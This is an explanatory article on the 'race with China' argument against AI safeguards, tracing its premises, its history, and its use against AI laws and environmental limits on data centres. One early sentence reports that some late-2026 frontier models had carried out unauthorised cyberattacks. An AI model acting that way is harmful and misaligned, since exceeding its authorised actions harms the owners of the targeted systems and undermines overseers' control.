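# The AI race as an argument against safeguards

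## What the race argument says and where it came from

The race argument is the claim that a country or company should drop, delay or weaken safeguards on artificial intelligence because they would let a competitor win. A safeguard is any rule, test, review or practice that helps prevent harm from AI or its infrastructure, such as safety testing, state AI laws and environmental review of data centres. In American politics the competitor is nearly always China. Phillips (2026) set out the debate for Washington Post readers in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, where the race argument was the main one against regulation.

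President Donald Trump gave a short version of the race argument in November 2026, when CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. According to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, he answered that the dangers were manageable and he did not "mind guardrails", but he wanted no regulation that would leave the country in "a deep second position". "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he said in an excerpt published in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Arab48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026) adds three points from the interview: China's president, Xi Jinping, was also keenly interested in AI, the winner would gain enormous power, and Beijing would carry on whatever Washington did.

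Nearly the whole argument is in those few remarks. Written out, it has five premises:

1. A rival seeks the same prize.
2. A lead gained now will last, and will matter.
3. Safeguards cost speed.
4. Losing would be worse than the risk that removing safeguards adds.
5. The rival will not restrain itself, whatever its competitor does.

The conclusion is that the safeguards should be removed, or at least those that slow development. Trump did not go that far in the interview. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had come closer in September, when he said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Reuters, cited in Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

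The conclusion needs all five premises, and a little arithmetic makes clear why. Let *d* be the amount by which dropping a safeguard lowers the chance of losing the race, and *L* the harm from losing. Let *r* be the amount by which dropping it raises the chance of a serious accident or misuse, and *H* the harm from that. On these terms it makes sense to drop the safeguard only if

*d* × *L* > *r* × *H*

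If the rival wants something else, there is no race. If the safeguard causes no delay, *d* is zero. It is also close to zero if the rival would slow down when its competitor does, since the gap between them would barely change. A lead that fades within months makes *L* small. Even if the advocate is right on all these points, the right-hand side may still be larger. Suppose someone gives each premise an independent 80 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is then about 33 per cent. The premises are probably not independent (a government determined to reach a prize first is also less likely to hold back), so the figure should be somewhat higher, but it cannot exceed 80 per cent.

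A race can therefore be real even if the argument fails, and some politicians accept the race but still want safeguards. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, told a conference in October 2026 that "China's not going to stop" and, at the same event, backed requiring developers to keep a "kill switch" for dangerous systems. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, members of both parties warned that America could lose its edge to China unless it strengthened safeguards, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). Both are examples of race framing, or describing AI development as a contest with a winner. Race framing is far more common than the race argument, and people who use it favor quite different policies.

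### Three contests under one word

The race argument depends heavily on what kind of AI the race is for. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models count changes with every major release. By late 2026 such models were solving complex, multi-step problems on their own, and some had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the usual Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests use across many industries. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

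The word "superintelligence" needs care in quotations from 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), a report on Trump's speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, notes that his administration prefers "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. So when Trump says that Xi is interested in superintelligence, he may mean only that Xi is interested in AI. That would not show that China is trying to build a machine that outthinks people.

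Companies compete with one another for customers, capital and staff. In CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*, Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman, said that firms know they need guardrails, but none wants to adopt them alone and "lose the industry race" to a competitor without any. This competition gives the race argument little support, because a law that binds every company in a country leaves their relative positions more or less unchanged, which is a reason to pass it. Such a law may not bind foreign companies, however. Fitzpatrick raised this problem next, saying that the outcome would be obvious if American firms accepted guardrails and China did not. He wanted an international agreement for that reason.

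Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that neither the military nor the economic competition between states has a finish line. In the military competition, dangerous capabilities keep accumulating with no fixed endpoint. Economic dominance is hard to hold because customers move between models according to price and convenience. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, takes nearly the opposite view of the two leading powers. It describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, and argues that no other state can secure independent access to every layer of the technology.

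A race to AGI, or beyond it to superintelligence, might have an end because one side could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals lastingly. Advocates of racing seldom use the phrase, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*; Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority" instead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, raised the question early, asking in slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019) whether such a race would have room for many winners and whether anyone could achieve unassailable leadership. He added that "beliefs matter", presumably because governments may act on their belief in a final prize whether or not there is one.

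People often use evidence from one of these contests to draw conclusions about another. For example, a Chinese model scoring just behind an American one on a test is evidence of how two companies' products compare, but it is weak evidence about whether the Chinese government is seeking AGI or which economy will gain more from AI.

### From China's 2017 plan to the "American technology stack"

According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017. Its writer is a critic of the race narrative and has co-written research on it with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so this is one side's history, though the dates and documents are public. In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and Vladimir Putin said that the nation that leads in AI would "become the ruler of the world". In 2019 *Killer Apps*, a paper from the Washington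 think tank CNAS, called that view commonplace in the world's capitals and warned that talk of an arms race misjudged the risks and added new ones.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal body led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, told Americans that China's plans and progress should concern them. It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. None of these measures would have removed a safeguard. At that point the race was mostly an argument for spending money and keeping technology from China. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022.

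OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and the goal of the race began to change. According to Transformer, three ideas then became popular in Washington: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. By 2024, the full AGI version of the argument was in print. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay "Situational Awareness". Amodei proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would build quickly while denying rivals the best chips. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) objected within the year that if superintelligence did confer a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would be extremely dangerous for that reason.

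Joe Biden's government combined the race framing with safeguards, including an executive order that required some safety reporting from AI companies. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

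Then the goal changed. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". For Sacks, winning came to mean that "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and standards. On this view, the United States wins through diffusion, the spread of its technology to other countries. The new goal reversed chip policy. China must not have the chips if the first country to reach AGI takes everything, but if market share decides the race, it is better to have Chinese systems running on American hardware than to push China into making its own, as Sacks argued.

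The administration that worried more about AGI kept more safeguards than the one that doubted AGI was near, even though a bigger prize should make risks easier to justify. Part of the explanation may be that people who expect AGI soon often also think it is dangerous, so they see more to fear both from losing the race and from the technology itself. Someone who expects an ordinary, if very valuable, technology sees less to fear from either and may regard safeguards simply as a cost to business.

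### The argument at full strength

Trump's remarks leave out most of the reasoning, which other advocates have supplied. Transformer quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called China winning global dominance the greatest single risk of AI. The same article quotes Aschenbrenner, who expected the Chinese Communist Party to wake up to AGI, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Both men fear that if China wins, an authoritarian state will have the power to impose its will on everyone else.

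Vice President JD Vance linked that fear to regulation at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, saying that excessive rules "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that he also told European governments that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies, intelligence services and surveillance. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has stated the trade-off more bluntly. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems whose aims do not quite match their users' aims.

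The best case one can build from these texts is roughly that a country can add a missing safeguard later but may never win back a lost lead, so when in doubt it should protect the lead. Leads in AI may last because frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, export controls limit the hardware a rival can get, and customers find it hard to leave a platform once they have built on it. (Abiri, who rejects the argument, lists these three mechanisms on its advocates' behalf.) An AI that helped build its own successor could widen the gap further.

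If the United States holds back and China builds the same systems without safeguards, Americans still bear much of the risk and have less power to deal with it. In the terms used earlier, *r* should count only the risk that American deregulation adds to the risk China already creates, and that may not be much. The country that leads can also set the rules. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that Trump made a version of this point in Ireland in September 2026, when he suggested that winning would itself help to address the risks.

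The race argument can also appeal to stability. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania, examines whether the greatest danger lies in the race or in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. If it lies in that period, there is some reason to get through it quickly.

This argument is serious, and it is strongest against a long halt by one country alone. Even there, the facts are open to dispute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a slowdown would endanger the American lead less than many people think. The common intuition, which it also describes, is that China would continue at its old speed and overtake the United States. The argument is much weaker against a duty to file safety reports, which might delay a developer by days. Sacks nevertheless used it against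 an order that Arbel and Tokson describe as imposing basic reporting requirements.

### The first critics

People have criticized the race narrative for almost as long as it has existed. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race to develop AI from the dangers of talking as though there were one. These dangers included corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that research groups were competing for a small pool of talented people and that China had announced ambitious goals. But they also looked for other descriptions of the rush toward powerful AI, ones that would encourage collaboration.

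The distinction matters because talk of a race can bring one about. Arbel and Tokson explain this with what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which one state invests to protect itself, the other sees the investment as a threat and responds in kind, and each then has new evidence that the race is real. If they are right, a rival's refusal to restrain itself depends partly on what its competitor says and does, so it can't be treated as fixed. Transformer reported that at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the White House's new AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. A single anecdote is weak evidence, but this is the kind of effect that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had worried about.

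Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, criticizes the claim that nations must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race, which Abiri calls the *Regulation Sacrifice*, but leaves aside whether "race" is the right word. In its strictest form, the claim holds that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Abiri's shorthand for this is "Win first, tidy up later". Few politicians say anything so absolute. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was closer to the usual position when he asked the Senate in 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Even that milder version accepts a safeguard only if it doesn't slow development.

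Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the Regulation Sacrifice. The "durable lead" assumption is that a burst of deregulated development produces a lead that rivals cannot quickly close. The "low drag" assumption, a slightly confusing label, is that oversight slows developers enough to matter, so removing it yields a real gain. The third is that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away. Abiri rejects all three, which correspond to the premises about a lasting lead, how much safeguards slow development, and the consequences of losing. The other two premises, that the rival wants the same prize and that nothing will make it hold back, are claims about China, which an American official can get wrong even with an accurate understanding of the United States.

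## How the argument is used against AI laws

People have used the race argument against technology laws since at least 2018. Some of the laws they opposed failed, some passed anyway, and a few came back in a weaker form. The argument did not necessarily cause the failures, because opponents of a bill usually also have money, friends in the governing party and objections unrelated to China, any of which may have been enough. The argument is more likely to have affected the outcome when the decision-maker gave it as the reason at the time than when it came up only afterwards or the decision-maker gave different reasons.

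### Facebook, the Senate hearings and SB 1047

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made an early version of the argument to the Senate in 2018. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Transformer quotes him warning of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. If America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, he said, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" that worked under different rules. The safeguard at stake was privacy regulation. Congress passed no general privacy law in the years that followed, but Zuckerberg's remark probably had little to do with that, since Congress had already been failing to pass one for years. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies,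 says the race gradually grew from a "sporadic talking point" into an institutional position that industry and national-security figures used against privacy and antitrust rules.

Witnesses also brought up China to warn against copying its rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry representatives and senators often appealed to an American way of regulating. Rijul Gupta, who ran the company DeepMedia AI, agreed that "something needs to be done" but cautioned senators against adopting the kind of rules China had put in place. His concern that China regulates too much is close to the opposite of the race argument, which assumes that China will not restrain itself. Both arguments favor lighter American rules, though, and a listener who already distrusts China may not notice the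 difference. The study also describes senators linking unhindered development to American values after industry representatives had done so. This suggests that the representatives influenced them, but the senators may already have believed it.

In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047 used the argument against the bill, which would have required companies to test their powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer calls it the first American proposal to do so. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, funded a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

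The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a company used its system in a high-risk setting. He also worried that it could hold back innovation. None of these reasons depends on China, so although the website's backers got the result they wanted, the veto is weak evidence that their warning about China persuaded him. Newsom had plenty of reason to listen to AI companies because they employ people and pay taxes in his state. A year after the veto, he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

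### Washington in 2025

The next safeguard to be removed was Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked on his first day in office. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence, to make companies share safety test results with the government before releasing models above a certain capability threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). David Sacks later defended the revocation by pointing to DeepSeek's R1, but R1 came out that same day, so it can hardly have been the reason. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology, so Trump would very likely have revoked it even if nobody had raised competition with China.

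The White House then asked for comments on a new AI Action Plan, and the leading companies submitted theirs in March 2025. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every policy proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright restrictions on training data. OpenAI also asked for relief from state AI laws. Google made similar requests on state laws and copyright, but warned that badly designed export controls could hurt American firms. Anthropic asked for stricter export controls and for the government to improve its testing of powerful models for national-security risks. Unlike the other two, it did not ask the government to override state laws.

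All three companies wrote about competition with China, but their recommendations followed their commercial interests and, in Anthropic's case, its long-standing views on safety and chips. Anthropic was in effect using the race to argue for a safeguard. The submissions are therefore better evidence of what the companies wanted than of what competition with China requires.

The administration published the plan in July 2025 as "Winning the Race". According to Arbel and Tokson, it called for removing barriers to innovation, cutting "red tape", and deleting references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal safety frameworks. Deleting a reference to diversity saves a developer almost no time, so the race cannot explain that part of the plan, which looks more like ordinary party politics. The plan also discouraged state AI regulation, according to Transformer.

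The plan reduced the government's role in some ways, but CERRE (2026), a Brussels think tank on regulation, also sees it as a move toward state influence over the whole AI technology stack, mostly in the name of beating China, which brings American policy closer to the Chinese model. The race argument was more prominent in the plan than in any other federal action of 2025, providing its title, opening sentence and main goal. But the administration had already chosen deregulation a few days after Trump took office, when he ordered officials to change policies that might inhibit AI development.

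### The fight over state laws

While the White House was writing its plan, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, which the House passed in May 2025. The moratorium was a form of *pre-emption*, in which a national law or order overrides state laws, but it included no federal safety rules to replace them.

Supporters of the moratorium relied heavily on the argument that America was competing with China. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, said when he announced a hearing that May that America should "outrace [China] in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", a lobbyist who warned that state-by-state rules would "only slow us down", and adverts that said "we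 can't let China get the upper hand".

Few senators disputed the premise. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposed the moratorium, said at the May hearing that "we want to win against China", as Abiri notes. The Senate nevertheless voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to strip the moratorium from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had collapsed. Still, the argument failed in about the best conditions it could have had, with a friendly president, Republican majorities in both chambers, well-funded lobbyists and agreement across the parties that China was a rival. The defeat is a fairly large exception to what Samm Sacks, a China scholar at the think tank New America, described to Transformer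 as an "open secret" in Washington, that anything with the word China attached to it gets done.

Supporters then tried to attach pre-emption to other legislation, and failed again. By March 2026 they were on a third attempt, this time with a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Trump had already acted alone in December 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14365. The order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In a post quoted in Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), Sacks argued that the states were creating 50 regulatory regimes that "threaten to stifle innovation and jeopardize America's lead in the AI race".

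Sacks combined two arguments that should be kept separate. If the problem is that companies must follow 50 sets of rules, one strict national law would solve it as well as one lenient law. If safeguards themselves make the country lose the race, a strict national law may be worse than the patchwork of state laws, because it slows every developer in the country. Industry groups mostly make the first argument, for consistent rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes the association's president, Matt Schruers, as saying that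 the real question is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not".

The White House took a harder line in the legislative framework it published in March 2026. It told Congress that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", although they could still enforce general laws on fraud and child protection, according to Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The framework would have affected Republican states too. Texas had passed an AI law with bipartisan support that, among other things, bans developing AI that encourages suicide or crime, and a law professor told the Associated Press that the framework could override parts of that law.

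In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on how companies build AI for three years. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and submit to independent audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, objected to the freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. In November, Trahan proposed to rewrite it with "floor preemption", under which a federal law overrides only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not endorsed the changes by the end of the month, according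 to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

By then Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Congress had still not passed a pre-emption law. The Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws, due within 90 days of the December executive order, was still stalled in May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

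Colorado is the closest the campaign against state laws has come to success. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original, though no court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The race argument may have contributed indirectly, since Sacks had used it to justify the federal campaign against state laws, but a federal lawsuit puts pressure on a state whatever the government's reason for suing.

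Elsewhere, the race argument did not stop states from passing AI laws. California and New York both enacted AI laws broadly in line with Biden's approach, CERRE notes, and Illinois has laws on biometric data and on AI in employment. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the CCIA had asked him to veto it. The association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills. Most bills of any kind fail, so that ratio is little evidence of the race argument's effect.

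### The order Trump would not sign

In early May 2026, Trump's own administration was considering a rule that would require developers to get government clearance before releasing some frontier models. Anthropic had shown a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and banks and officials were worried. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the proposed rule to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines.

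The draft that reached Trump was much milder. According to a New York Times report relayed by Broadband Breakfast, developers could have chosen to give the government their models 14 to 90 days before public release. Agencies would have used that time to look for weaknesses that could affect banks, utilities and other critical systems.

On 21 May, Trump called off the signing ceremony for an executive order on AI hours before it was due to start. He told reporters that America was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", as Binkley (2026) reported in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*. He also said he did not like parts of the text.

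This episode ties the argument to an outcome more closely than any other, because the person with the power to decide gave the race as his reason on the day he decided, and no vote or court ruling came between his decision and the outcome. The argument was also weak. A company that feared losing time to a Chinese rival could have declined to take part, so the order would have slowed the country very little unless companies felt unable to refuse.

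By 3 June Trump had signed an executive order on AI, which the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026) discusses. If this was a revised version of the earlier order, the race argument delayed the safeguard by less than two weeks, although it may also have changed the order's contents. Officials later circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies that build the most advanced models. That order also stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

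### September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed that the industry slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. Trump responded the next day that the United States led China and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He accepted that there could be guardrails but didn't name any, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

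Doubting the dangers of AI and fearing a loss to China are separate objections to safeguards. Trump needs the second only if the dangers are real, since a safeguard against an imaginary danger brings no benefit anyway. He then has to argue that losing the race would be worse. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he and his allies dismissed the industry's worries as either overblown or self-serving, which suggests that their opposition rested in large part on doubt about the risks. Trump had not softened by 21 September, when he posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", and soon afterwards he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" the technology in a speech to the United Nations (The Conversation, *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China*, 2026).

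House Speaker Mike Johnson said on CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development, according to Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. He also acknowledged the need for "some guardrails, some safety measures" and wanted to bring industry leaders together for "one big meeting". Two days later he ruled out a moratorium, but said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should," according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

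It is hard to fit that last remark into the race argument. American developers that slow down by choice lose as much ground to China as developers that slow down under a law. If Johnson was content with a voluntary slowdown, his objection was at least partly to the government ordering one, and plenty of Republicans would hold that view if China had no AI industry. (He may have assumed that no company would really slow down, in which case the offer cost him nothing.)

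Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that AI companies should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Qi, citing Reuters, reported his remarks in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. As reported, Bessent did not say which safeguards, if any, should be relaxed or dropped.

Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the autumn recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, criticized the Republicans for letting members go home for the last part of September. The race argument gave Trump and Johnson a public reason not to act, but Congress had also been divided over AI regulation for years, and a midterm election was seven weeks away. In early December the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

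### Who pays for the argument

Companies that would have to follow AI laws have paid for much of the campaign against them. *When the Chips are Down*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces this in a study of how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to seek export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Transformer's history of the race narrative draws largely on that study and follows the narrative through newspaper adverts, testimony, policy submissions and lobbying campaigns.

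Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete with it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

This kind of evidence is good at showing who made the argument and what they stood to gain, but it can't show how often the argument worked. That would require comparing bills whose opponents brought up China with similar bills whose opponents did not, and the study covers only cases in which someone did. The study was also written by critics of the narrative. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded two of the research groups that appear to have shaped Biden's thinking on chips. The article nonetheless includes those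 groups among those who promoted the race.

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favor AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs of its own and funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group whose adverts warned of a race with China. The group's chief executive said that a rush of state laws would let China "surge ahead".

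WIRED found that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos casting China as a technological threat, according to *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026). Viewers who do not know about the payments may well assume the influencers are giving their own opinions.

The money and the argument nearly always come together, so their effects are hard to separate. A legislator who votes against a bill after hearing about China from a well-funded lobbyist may be responding to the argument, to the prospect of adverts at the next election, or to neither. Some legislators seem to believe the argument. According to Fortune (2026), technology executives and members of Congress agreed at the Hill and Valley Forum, a conference for the two groups held in March 2026, that the race had become an existential battle, and China came up in nearly every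 session. But neither agreement on this framing nor the money got a moratorium through the Senate.

### What the public wants

Large majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans support more regulation of AI, according to The Conversation in September 2026, which also cites polling in which about 8 in 10 Americans shared concerns about unchecked AI growth. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that autumn in which three in four thought AI companies were not doing enough to keep their products from seriously harming society. Someone could hold that view and still prefer that the companies fix the problem themselves.

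For a more careful study in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including about 2,000 each in the United States and China. They asked, "Generally speaking, to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Support was strong in all seven countries and highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Left-right ideology made no difference to support, despite how partisan the fight in Washington has become.

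It is easy to agree that AI "requires regulation" when the question mentions no drawbacks, so Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of made-up proposals. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, left control to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation (roughly 56 per cent against 44), which was about four times the effect of either of the other features. Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety. Respondents in China also leaned towards safety, but the result was not statistically significant.

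Americans prefer safety to innovation, though a 12-point gap means that a large minority of choices went the other way. This does not show that they would choose safety if the alternative were falling behind China. The experiment gives a small hint that competition matters to people. Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where public preferences tend to reflect a country's competitive position.

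They did not vary whether a proposal mentioned China, so their results cannot show whether the race argument changes minds. A direct test would describe the same safety law to everyone, tell a randomly chosen half that it might help China catch up, and compare support in the two groups. Ideally, it would also tell some people that China has its own AI regulations, since the argument depends on voters' beliefs about China as well as their fears.

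The midterms can't replace such a test. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate, and Lau and colleagues read this as a mandate for Congress to act. The poll shows that voters cared about the subject, but a voter worried about losing to China could have given the same answer as one who wanted stricter rules.

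## How the argument is used against environmental limits on data centres

According to the race argument, a country that wants to win at AI needs computing power, and therefore data centres. These take up land and use a great deal of electricity, and environmental rules delay both the data centres and the power plants that supply them. An argument about a few dozen gas turbines in Mississippi can therefore turn into one about national security.

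The largest proposed data centres would draw up to 5 gigawatts, enough for about 3.75 million American households, according to *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026), an article by Food & Water Watch, a campaign group that wants to halt data centre construction. Data centres qualify for federal fast-tracking at 100 megawatts, which at the same rate would supply 75,000 households.

Dropping environmental limits carries different risks for a country than dropping AI safety laws. Skipping a safety test on a model may do great harm or none. Skipping an air permit does less harm at worst, but the harm is much more certain and falls mostly on people who live nearby. Environmental limits are also harder to postpone until the race is over, because a power plant can run for decades and adding pollution controls later is expensive.

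The infrastructure chapter of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan contrasted stagnant American energy capacity with China's rapidly growing grid and treated faster building as necessary for AI dominance. The legal documents that relax particular protections are less specific about who the rival is.

### The energy emergency and the permitting order

Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office. In the order, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (White House, 2025), he argued that the power needs of "the next generation of technology" would soon make an existing shortage much worse, and that the country needed reliable electricity to stay at the forefront of innovation. He mentioned "hostile foreign actors" but did not name China or AI.

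President Trump told agencies to use emergency procedures under the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Water Act, which protects wetlands and rivers from construction. In an emergency, an agency can act first and finish the wildlife review afterwards. He also ordered the committee that can exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act altogether to meet at least quarterly. His definition of energy covered oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat and hydropower, but left out wind and solar. In January 2026 he extended the energy emergency for a year. His notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (Federal Register, 2026), lists "stalling technological innovation" among the dangers of a shortage.

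The July 2025 permitting order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), covers funding, federal land, and reviews and permits under several environmental laws. One of these, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Agencies can skip the detailed study for a *categorical exclusion*, a type of action that normally has no significant effect. Trump gave agencies ten days to list their existing exclusions and told them to work with the White House on new ones for data centres and the power plants, transmission lines and factories that serve them.

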